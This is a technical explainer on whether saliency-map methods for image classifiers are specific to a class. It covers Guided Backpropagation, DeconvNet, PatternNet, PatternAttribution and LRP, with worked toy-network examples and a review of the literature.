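# Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: which saliency maps are specific to a class?

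## What is a saliency map, and when is it specific to a class?

A saliency map is an image-sized array that gives each pixel a value for its part in a neural network's output. Researchers usually overlay it in colour on the original image to show which parts mattered when the network labelled the image "zebra" or "greyhound". Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are three methods for computing such maps. Each works backwards, layer by layer, from the network's score for one class to the pixels.

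The resulting maps often look sharp and sensible, but many look nearly the same whichever class the user asks about. This is a serious defect in a map meant to explain the score of one class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) mentions work that applied one form of LRP to brain scans to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease. A map that outlined the same tissue for "healthy" and "diseased" would be useless for that purpose.

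### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class it covers. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, called its filter, and adds up the results. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. The layer applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that responds to stripes will respond to them anywhere in the picture. In a dense, or fully connected, layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below.

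Two simpler operations sit between these layers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Max-pooling shrinks an array by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. At the top, a dense layer returns the logits, which are the raw scores for the classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one.

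One real example is the network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used to introduce the gradient map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It has five convolutional layers followed by dense ones, the last of which returns 1,000 logits. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, the standard dataset in this field, and its highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Most published comparisons use AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are variations on this design. VGG-16 has more layers than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 has still more, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. All three date from 2012 to 2015.

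### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for class $c$ were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. Then the size of each weight would tell you how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

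$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three to make the gradient map. A pixel is bright in this map if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. This is slightly different from the pixel having contributed to the score, because a neuron whose ReLU outputs zero passes back a gradient of zero, even if the pixels feeding into it caused that zero output.

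The backward pass is worth writing out, because all three methods start from it. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, with the bias terms folded into the weights, the gradient of logit $k$ in a network of $n$ layers is

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1\, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_n^T\, v_k$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$. The mask $M_l$ has a 1 for each neuron whose ReLU was active on this image and a 0 for the others. The vector $v_k$ has a 1 for the target class, the class whose logit is propagated backwards, and a 0 for the others.

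The target class enters this formula only once, through $v_k$ at the far right. Every other factor depends only on the network and the image, so it is the same for zebra and elephant. The two maps can therefore differ only if some of the difference in $v_k$ remains after propagation down through every layer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network with two pixels and two classes makes this concrete. It has two hidden ReLU units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and two logits, $A$ and $B$:

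- $h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$
- $h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2)$
- $A = 2h_1 - h_2$
- $B = 2h_2 - h_1$

The image $x = (1, 1)$ gives hidden units $h = (3, 3)$ and logits $A = B = 3$.

The gradient for $A$ starts at the top layer, which sends 2 back to $h_1$ and −1 back to $h_2$. Both ReLUs are open, so both signals pass. The first pixel receives 2·2 from $h_1$ and −1·1 from $h_2$, a total of 3. The second pixel receives 2·1 and −1·2, a total of 0. The gradient for $A$ is therefore (3, 0), and the same steps give (0, 3) for $B$.

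This network also lets us check whether those maps are right. As long as both ReLUs stay open, substituting the hidden units into the logits gives $A = 3x_1$ and $B = 3x_2$, so all the evidence for $A$ comes from the first pixel and all the evidence for $B$ comes from the second. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers $A$ from 3 to 0 and leaves $B$ at 3. The second pixel does reach $A$ by two routes, but its contributions of +2 through $h_1$ and −2 through $h_2$ cancel, and this cancellation depends on the negative signal.

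The toy example also shows why these maps start from logits rather than probabilities. A class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason when describing a companion technique that generates an image to suit a class. In the toy example, which has two classes, the gradient at $x = (1, 1)$ is (0.75, −0.75) for the probability of $A$ and (−0.75, 0.75) for the probability of $B$. The gradient map takes absolute values, so it would be the same for both classes.

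The gradient of a logit isn't always specific to a class either. Suppose the image is $x = (1, -1)$, which is possible because preprocessing often subtracts the average image and leaves some pixels negative. Then $h_2$ is inactive, the gradient for $A$ is (4, 2) and the gradient for $B$ is (−2, −1). Without their signs, the two maps differ only in brightness. Something similar happens in real networks. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) credit Mahendran and Vedaldi with showing in 2016 that the plain gradient, like Guided Backpropagation, tends to give maps that barely respond to the class. The gradient is therefore a useful but imperfect reference point in what follows.

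### Changing with the class, and marking the right evidence

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied a common form of LRP to VGG-16, using a photograph of a zebra and an elephant in which the classifier gave both animals a high score. The zebra map and the elephant map each highlighted both animals. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) had already reported the same problem for Guided Backpropagation in *Grad-CAM*, where the "tiger cat" and "boxer" maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog were nearly identical.

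Class sensitivity and class discrimination are separate goals for a saliency method, though the literature often treats them as one. A method is class-sensitive if its map changes when the target class changes. It is class-discriminative if its map marks the evidence for the target class and not the evidence for other classes. For example, suppose an image contains a zebra and an elephant. A method that highlights the elephant when the target class is "zebra" and the zebra when it is "elephant" is class-sensitive but not class-discriminative.

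*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) merges the two ideas. Under the heading of class label sensitivity, it calls for class-discriminative maps but measures the average distance between the maps for two labels, which can only show that they differ. It reports that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, responded better to the choice of class than other methods did, yet its "cat" map still covered both the cat and the dog. It also reports that Deep Taylor Decomposition, a close relative of LRP, sometimes gave a large distance because the map for a class with a negative logit was blank. A large distance of this kind doesn't show whether the other map marks the right animal.

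The usual sensitivity score has the same limit. Rebuffi and colleagues correlate the map for the network's highest-scoring class with the map for its lowest-scoring class. They look for a value near zero, since the lowest-scoring class is presumably absent from the picture. A value near 1 means the method produces nearly the same map for both classes. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) defines its score in the same way but leaves the choice of similarity measure open. That choice can change the result considerably. For example, the toy network's two gradient maps, (3, 0) and (0, 3), have a correlation of −1 but a cosine similarity of 0. If a faulty method swapped the maps, giving (0, 3) for $A$ and (3, 0) for $B$, neither score would change.

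So a sensitivity score can show that a method is bad, but not that it is good. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency methods on time series, similarly notes that sensitivity is not strictly tied to how well a map captures the model's behaviour. It treats a low score as a warning that the map may be misleading or that the classifier may have failed to learn the right features for the two classes.

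Similar classes, such as two breeds of cat, share most of their evidence, so their saliency maps might look much alike even if both maps are faithful.

*CASE* (2025) uses a harder test, comparing the maps for a network's top two guesses instead of its best and worst. It measures how much the strongest 5% of features overlap. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed as a class-discriminative alternative, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and draws a coarse map from there. It separated the cat from the dog in 2016, but on the top-two test it often failed to give significantly different maps, especially on ResNet and VGG networks. This may be partly a fault in the method and partly real overlap between the classes, and we can't tell how much each contributes from the overlap score alone.

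The right evidence for a class may include things other than the object itself. Selvaraju and colleagues define a class-discriminative map as one that localises the target category in the image, which is easy to test by checking whether the map highlights the object. In one photograph from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), however, the map for "sink" highlights the faucet. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to faucets and sinks often appearing together, and count it as a failure. It is one if the goal is to find sinks. But if the faucet raises the network's "sink" score, it is evidence for that class and the map is right to highlight it.

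One solution is to design a test with a known answer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) arranges four images in a grid, passes each one separately through the network's spatial layers, and gives each its own classification head. Only one image can then influence a given score, so highlighting any of the other three in that score's saliency map is certainly an error.

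### Why photographs of one object hide the fault

If the photograph contained only the zebra and not the elephant, a method that outlines any animal, whatever the target class, would produce a map for "zebra" that looks correct. The same problem arises in the toy network with a method that returns the image itself as the map. For the image (1, 0), it returns (1, 0), which correctly identifies the first pixel as the evidence for $A$. For the image (1, 1), it returns (1, 1) for both classes, which shows that the map is not specific to a class.

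A map that ignores the class can still score well on real test sets. Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of a map falls on an object of the target class. As a baseline, they ignored the network and pointed at the centre of every image, which scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. The score fell to 42.6% when they kept only the cases where the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Gu and colleagues also found that pointing at the centre does surprisingly well on ImageNet, where a typical photograph shows one labelled object, large and in the middle. A good score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a method can tell one class from another.

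### Three changes to the backward pass

Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and LRP leave the classifier's weights and logits unchanged and differ from the gradient only in the rule for sending the signal back down. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient but also sets negative backward signals to zero at each ReLU. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by a matching entry of a "pattern" estimated from data. LRP distributes the logit among the neurons below as "relevance". These changes tend to produce cleaner pictures than the gradient's speckle, but a clean picture doesn't show that the method has found what the network uses. An edge detector also gives a clean picture of a zebra, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* points out, and it involves no classifier or training. Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's map stays the same when they replace the last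 layer's weights with random numbers. Since that layer produces the logits, a map that doesn't depend on it cannot faithfully explain the prediction. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from altered backward passes represent the input information used in a decision rather than how much each pixel counted, which would explain why the maps look as clean as the photograph.

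## How does Guided Backpropagation make its map?

Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient with one extra step at each ReLU. The step comes from DeconvNet, a method for showing what a single neuron inside a network responds to. Neither method was originally meant to explain why a network scores one class higher than another.

### DeconvNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, set out to show which pattern in an image had caused a given neuron to respond. They ran the image through the network, kept one activation in the chosen layer, set the others to zero, and sent the remaining one back towards the pixels. DeconvNet reverses each layer in three steps:

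- Unpooling: the output of max-pooling doesn't show where each value came from, so the forward pass records the positions in "switches". DeconvNet puts each value back at its recorded position and fills the rest with zeros.
- Rectification: DeconvNet sets negative values to zero. The outputs of a ReLU are never negative, and Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.
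- Filtering: DeconvNet applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to carry the signal down to the layer below.

The pictures were useful for studying features. One filter in the fifth layer responded strongly to image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the pictures showed that it was responding to grass in the background. The pictures also exposed faults in the first two layers of AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus fixed these with smaller, more closely spaced filters, and the error on ImageNet's validation images fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

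They did suggest that the pictures implicitly show which parts of an image help to tell classes apart, since the network had learned its filters by classifying. But to find out what the class output depended on, they ran a separate test, sliding a grey square over the photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. The two methods sometimes gave different results. In one photograph, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. In another, the strongest feature responded to the text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A class score draws on many features, so a picture of the strongest one can miss what affects the score.

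Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient layer by layer and found that they differ only at the ReLU. Both use the flipped filters at a convolutional layer, and both send the signal to the position of the largest value at a max-pooling layer.

### A network with no switches

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether image classifiers need max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer that moves its filters two positions at a time, which shrinks the array just as pooling does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their best network of this kind had an error of 9.08%, against 9.74% for the version with pooling. They then trained a larger network without pooling on ImageNet and wanted to see what its neurons had learned.

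DeconvNet was a poor fit for this network. Without pooling there are no switches, and the rectification step depends only on the backward signal, so the image affects the calculation only through the strength of the starting activation. For a given neuron, DeconvNet therefore produces the same picture for every image, varying only in brightness. This worked in the first three layers, where one pattern can represent what a filter responds to. In higher layers, the pictures had no sharp, recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explained that neurons there respond to many different-looking inputs, which no single picture can represent.

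The picture had to depend on the image in some other way. The ordinary gradient already depends on the image, because it passes a signal only through neurons that were active on that image. Springenberg and colleagues combined this condition with DeconvNet's and called the result Guided Backpropagation.

### The rule at a ReLU

Let $y$ be the number that enters a ReLU in the forward pass, and let $R$ be the signal that arrives at its output in the backward pass. The three methods send the following signal $T$ further down:

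$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:}\quad & T = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\; R\\
\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & T = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\; R\\
\text{Guided Backpropagation:}\quad & T = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\; R
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Four cases cover everything that can happen:

| Forward input $y$ | Backward signal $R$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
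|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor $\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$ equals $\max(0, R)$, a ReLU applied to the backward signal. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) call it the backward ReLU in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, and use it to prove that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple random network.

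Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because these belong to neurons that lower the activation being visualized, and they wanted to see only what raises it. This blocking is the "guidance" from the higher layers that gave the method its name.

"Striving for Simplicity" compared the three methods by eye. DeconvNet needs switches from max-pooling layers, so the paper added max-pooling to its network after training. Guided Backpropagation gave equally sharp pictures with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling late may have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so the paper repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, which was trained with max-pooling. Guided Backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

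"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" claims that the method gives sharper pictures of "descriptive image regions", which is a weaker claim than explaining a class decision. Some of the paper's pictures start from the layer that holds the class scores, but each shows only the highest-scoring class for its image, so they cannot show whether a second class would give a different picture.

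Other researchers soon used the method to explain outputs. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied it to a model that answers questions about images, and traced the predicted answer back to the image and the words of the question. It started from the answer's probability instead of its logit, so the scores of other answers could also affect the map. In the same year, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM to make Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to Grad-CAM's coarse class map.

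### The full algorithm

To make a map for one image and one target class:

1. Run the image through the network. Record which ReLUs had a positive input and, if there is max-pooling, where each largest value was.
2. Start the backward signal at the logits, with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class.
3. At a dense or convolutional layer, send the signal down through the same weights that the forward pass used, as the gradient does. At max-pooling, send it to the recorded position.
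4. At a ReLU, set the signal to zero wherever the forward input was not positive or the backward signal is negative.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels, which gives one value for each colour channel of each pixel.
6. Combine the channels into one value per pixel and draw the result.

In the notation used earlier for the gradient, with $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$ applied to each entry of a vector, steps 2 to 5 compute

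$$s_k = W_1^T M_1\,\sigma\Big(W_2^T M_2\,\sigma\big(\cdots M_{n-1}\,\sigma(W_n^T v_k)\big)\Big)$$

Removing every $\sigma$ gives the gradient. There is no $\sigma$ at the pixels, so the map can contain negative values even though the signal was never negative just below a ReLU. These negative values come from negative weights in the first layer's filters, and they mark pixels where a lower value would strengthen the features that the signal passed through.

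Step 6 can use the largest absolute value, as the gradient map does. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, describes the usual options as a sum or a norm, which measures overall size without regard to sign. The choice can change the picture considerably. For example, a pixel with the values 2, −1 and −1 is bright if we take the largest absolute value but vanishes if we take the sum, which is zero. Alber also notes that Guided Backpropagation does not reproduce the colours of the image, so he draws its output as a heatmap.

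Implementations also differ in where they apply step 4. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried two versions, one that applies the rule at every ReLU and one that applies it only at ReLUs in the convolutional layers. The second version uses the plain gradient in the dense layers, so it keeps negative signals in the layers nearest the output, where the backward pass starts from the chosen class. A map labelled "Guided Backpropagation" could come from either version.

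### What clipping removes in the toy network

In the toy network from the previous section, $A = 2h_1 - h_2$ and $B = 2h_2 - h_1$, and both ReLUs are open for the image (1, 1).

With $A$ as the target class, the signal that reaches the hidden units is (2, −1). The backward ReLU clips it to (2, 0). Multiplying the 2 at $h_1$ by that unit's weights, 2 and 1, gives the map (4, 2). With $B$ as the target, the signal is (−1, 2), the clipped signal is (0, 2) and the map is (2, 4). These two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.8, compared with 0 for the gradient maps, (3, 0) and (0, 3).

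Clipping removed the −1 that belonged to $h_2$. Without clipping, it would have subtracted 1 from the first pixel's value in the map and 2 from the second's, giving (3, 0) instead of (4, 2). The map for $A$ is therefore the gradient of $2h_1$, which is only one of the two terms in the formula for $A$. The second pixel's two contributions to $A$ should cancel, but Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive one.

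Both maps still contain some class information here, since the brighter pixel in each is the one that affects that map's class. But the maps now also have a part in common, because each one highlights a pixel that affects only the other class.

Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet differ on the image (1, −1), where $h_2$ is inactive and the logits are $A = 2$ and $B = -1$. Both methods give (4, 2) for $A$. For $B$, DeconvNet gives (2, 4), entirely through the inactive $h_2$. Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 0), because the backward ReLU blocks the signal to $h_1$ and the forward mask blocks the signal to $h_2$.

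### Why the values are hard to interpret

A derivative gives the effect of a small change. If the map (4, 2) were the derivative of $A$, raising the second pixel by 0.1 would raise $A$ by 0.2, but $A$ doesn't change. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, describing what their method computes as an "imputed version" of the gradient.

The values don't add up to the logit either. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding the results gives the logit. For $A$ at (1, 1) this is 3·1 + 0·1 = 3. Using the Guided Backpropagation values instead of the gradient gives 4·1 + 2·1 = 6, twice the logit. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that DeconvNet discards negative evidence, and that it doesn't normalise the signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the final heatmap. Both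 points also apply to Guided Backpropagation. Its values can rank the pixels within one map, but they don't measure amounts of evidence, and we can't use them to compare the totals for different classes.

Guided Backpropagation can also give zero to a pixel that affects the score. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), neither DeconvNet nor Guided Backpropagation satisfies the sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero value for a feature if changing it alone changes the output. For example, the map for $B$ at (1, −1) is blank, even though setting the first pixel to zero raises $B$ from −1 to 0. The plain gradient can break this axiom too, but here it gives the pixel −2.

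Clipping also affects comparisons between classes. The gradient for $A - B$ equals the gradient for $A$ minus the gradient for $B$, which is (3, −3) in the toy network. With Guided Backpropagation, subtracting the map for $B$ from the map for $A$ gives (2, −2), while starting the backward pass from $A - B$ gives (6, 3). The second pixel counts against $A$ in the first result but in favour of $A$ in the second, and the method's definition doesn't specify which to use.

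### Networks without ReLUs

The method assumes that a neuron is either on or off, which isn't true in many newer networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activations the design norm in modern architectures. Among the networks it tests, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, also known as Swish. ResNet101 still uses ReLUs, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLUs with smooth parts.

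*DAVE* (2026) writes both smooth functions as $f(y) = y\,\phi(y)$, where $\phi$ is a gate that opens gradually. For GELU, $\phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $y$. For Swish, it is the sigmoid function. A ReLU has the same form, with a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 at $y = 0$.

The condition $R > 0$ carries over to these networks unchanged, but one could keep the condition $y > 0$, replace it with the gate $\phi(y)$, or replace it with the derivative of $f$. All three options are identical for a ReLU. For GELU at $y = 1$, they give 1, 0.84 and 1.08.

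Using the derivative also makes the result depend on when the clipping happens, because GELU's derivative is negative for some inputs. At $y = -1$ it is about −0.08, so multiplying a backward signal of −1 by it gives +0.08. Clipping before the multiplication gives 0, and clipping afterwards gives 0.08. The order makes no difference on a ReLU, so nobody had to choose one, and existing software differs. Alber's code clips before it applies the derivative, while Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, clips afterwards.

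Most software avoids the choice by changing only the ReLUs. AUCMEDI, a medical-imaging library from frankkramer-lab, replaces a layer's activation only if it is exactly the ReLU function. Olympus changes ReLU layers by default but lets the user name another type of activation layer. The method is also still applied to ReLU networks. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to trace the class logits of a heart-signal classifier back to the recording, changing the backward pass only at the ReLUs.

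Guided Backpropagation can mislead someone who runs it on a newer network. Captum's implementation changes only ReLU modules and, according to its documentation, misses any ReLU written as a plain function call. If a network's only activations are GELUs, Captum changes nothing and returns the ordinary gradient as the Guided Backpropagation result. It doesn't report an error, and it still prints its usual message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations.

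## How do PatternNet and PatternAttribution make their maps?

Unlike Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution keep the gradient's rule at each ReLU, but they replace the weights in the backward pass. PatternNet replaces a neuron's weights with its "pattern", the direction in which the neuron's input varies as its output varies. PatternAttribution replaces them with the entry-by-entry product of the weights and the pattern.

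Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced both methods in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. They reasoned that a method for explaining deep networks should at least work on a weighted sum, the simplest neural network. DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP all failed this test.

### Why the weights of a linear model mislead

The problem first came up in brain imaging, where researchers often train a linear model on recordings from many sensors, then look at its weights to see which parts of the brain carry the signal. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed that this can give badly misleading results. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region. To predict well, the model may also need to subtract noise,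 which it measures in an unaffected region. Both regions then get large weights, because the weights show how to extract the signal rather than where it is.

Kindermans and colleagues reduced this to two input values, which we can think of as two pixels:

$$x = s + d, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} y, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the number the model should recover, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The signal $s$ is the part of the input that carries $y$, and the distractor $d$ is the rest. The first pixel is $y + \varepsilon$ and the second is $\varepsilon$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $y$ exactly, so the best weights are $w = (1, -1)$. Kindermans and colleagues call this weight vector the filter, and they call the signal's direction, $(1, 0)$, the pattern.

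The second pixel contains no information about $y$, yet its weight is as large as the first pixel's. The direction of the weights depends mostly on the distractor. If the distractor's direction were (1, 2), the best weights for the same signal would be (1, −0.5). If the signal moved to the second pixel and the distractor stayed the same, the weights would only change sign, to (−1, 1).

When $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. The gradient is (1, −1), and DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation give the same map because they differ from the gradient only at ReLUs, and this model has none. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (2.5, −2). These values add up to the output, but they consist of (0.5, 0) from the signal and (2, −2) from the distractor. The 2 and the −2 cancel in the sum, but both remain visible in a map because they are on different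 pixels. With $\varepsilon = -2$, the map would be (−1.5, 2), although the signal and the output are the same. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of LRP maps made with the z-rule to these distractor contributions. The z-rule shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions, which in ReLU networks amounts to gradient times input.

The signal in this input is (0.5, 0). Multiplying it by the weights gives the pixels' contributions to the output, which are also (0.5, 0).

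### How to estimate a pattern

We know the signal here only because we built the data ourselves. In a trained network we know the weights and the inputs, but they don't determine the signal. Any split of the input is consistent with the model if the signal gives the output, $w^T s = y$, and the distractor adds nothing to it, $w^T d = 0$. The correct split meets both conditions, but so do infinitely many others, such as a signal of (1, 0.5) with a distractor of (1.5, 1.5).

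Kindermans and colleagues choose between them by looking at many inputs. If a split is right, the distractor part shouldn't contain any information about the output, so it shouldn't covary with it. All of the covariance between input and output must then come from the signal. For a linear neuron, the signal is the pattern $a$ times the output $y = w^T x$, so

$$\operatorname{cov}[x, y] = \operatorname{cov}[a y, y] = a \operatorname{var}(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, y]}{\operatorname{var}(y)}$$

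If the noise in the example is independent of $y$, the first pixel's covariance with $y$ is $\operatorname{var}(y)$ and the second pixel's is zero. This gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues derived this formula in 2014, and brain researchers still use it under the name "Haufe transformation". For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to the weights of a model trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity.

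### Neurons with a ReLU

A ReLU complicates this. It discards every negative value, so the weights only have to cancel the distractor in inputs that make the neuron fire. What happens in the other inputs can be quite different. Kindermans and colleagues therefore fit one pattern, $a_+$, to the inputs with $y > 0$ and another, $a_-$, to the rest. With $y$ as the value that enters the ReLU,

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^T\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - w^T\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

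where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs with $y > 0$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that $w^T a_+ = 1$.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, −1) and the data are the four inputs (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The values entering the ReLU are 1, 2, −1 and −2, so the neuron fires only for (1, 0) and (2, 0). The linear formula uses all four inputs and gives the pattern (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying this by the weights gives (0.5, 0.5), which assigns half the credit to the second pixel, even though that pixel is zero whenever the neuron fires. The two-part formula gives $a_+ = (1, 0)$, which is still (1, 0) after multiplying by the weights.

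### The two backward passes

Once we have a pattern for every neuron, the backward pass is the gradient's with different matrices. Let $A_l$ hold the patterns of layer $l$, arranged in the same way as the weights in $W_l^T$. For the target class $k$, with logit $f_k$, the two maps are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PatternNet:}\quad & A_1 M_1\, A_2 M_2 \cdots A_n\, v_k\, f_k\\
\text{PatternAttribution:}\quad & (W_1^T \odot A_1)\, M_1\, (W_2^T \odot A_2)\, M_2 \cdots (W_n^T \odot A_n)\, v_k\, f_k
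\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. As in the gradient, the masks $M_l$ block the backward signal at inactive neurons, so only the $a_+$ patterns affect the map. Neither method sets negative backward signals to zero. The target class enters through $v_k$ and the logit $f_k$, which only scales the map.

PatternNet estimates the signal, which Kindermans and colleagues draw in the image's colour channels. PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of the signal contributes to the logit, and they draw it as a heatmap. If a neuron has the weights (1, 0), and its two input pixels have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, its pattern is (1, 0.5). PatternNet gives the second pixel a value because it varies with the first, even though it has no effect on the neuron. PatternAttribution multiplies that value by the pixel's weight of zero, so the pixel gets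 no attribution.

Because $w^T a_+ = 1$, the entries of $w \odot a_+$ add up to 1. A neuron therefore hands down exactly as much relevance as it receives, which is also the central idea of LRP. Kindermans and colleagues in fact present PatternAttribution as a version of Deep Taylor Decomposition. That method picks a "root point" $x_0$ for each neuron, an input at which the neuron's weighted sum is zero, and distributes the neuron's relevance $R$ like this:

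$$R_{\text{inputs}} = \frac{w \odot (x - x_0)}{w^T x}\, R$$

Choosing a root point means deciding which part of the input is the distractor. If $x_0$ is the distractor, then $x - x_0$ is the signal, $a\,w^T x$. The $w^T x$ cancels and leaves $w \odot a$ times $R$, which is PatternAttribution's rule. For the input (2.5, 2), three common choices give three different answers:

| What counts as signal | Root point | Estimated signal | Attribution |
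|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input, as in the z-rule | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) |
| The part along the weights | (2.25, 2.25) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| The part along the pattern | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

All three root points are valid and all three attributions add up to the output, 0.5, so this sum is no evidence that an attribution is right. Kindermans and colleagues say that DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation make the middle row's assumption, since both send signals back along the weights.

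### Both methods on the small network

The two-class network from the earlier sections has $h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$ when its ReLUs are open, with $A = 2h_1 - h_2$ and $B = 2h_2 - h_1$. The patterns depend on the data, so we assume that the two pixels are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and we treat the hidden units as linear.

The pattern of $h_1$ is then (2, 1)/5, and multiplying it by the weights (2, 1) gives (0.8, 0.2). The result for $h_2$ is (0.2, 0.8). At the top, each hidden unit has a variance of 5 and the covariance between them is 4, so their covariances with $A$ are 6 and 3. Dividing these by the variance of $A$, which is 9, gives the pattern (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying the pattern by the weights (2, −1) gives (4/3, −1/3).

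For the image (1, 1), the logit is $A = 3$, so $h_1$ receives 4 and $h_2$ receives −1. The first pixel gets 4·0.8 − 1·0.2 = 3, and the second gets 4·0.2 − 1·0.8 = 0. PatternAttribution's map for $A$ is therefore (3, 0), and by symmetry its map for $B$ is (0, 3). Both maps are correct, since $A = 3x_1$ and $B = 3x_2$. Guided Backpropagation gave (4, 2) for $A$ and (2, 4) for $B$. Correlating the two pixels doesn't change PatternAttribution's maps.

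So PatternAttribution's rule doesn't remove information about the class by itself, at least on a network this shallow. That information is lost only in deeper networks, where the rule multiplies many of these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues found that this product tends towards one direction whatever the target class.

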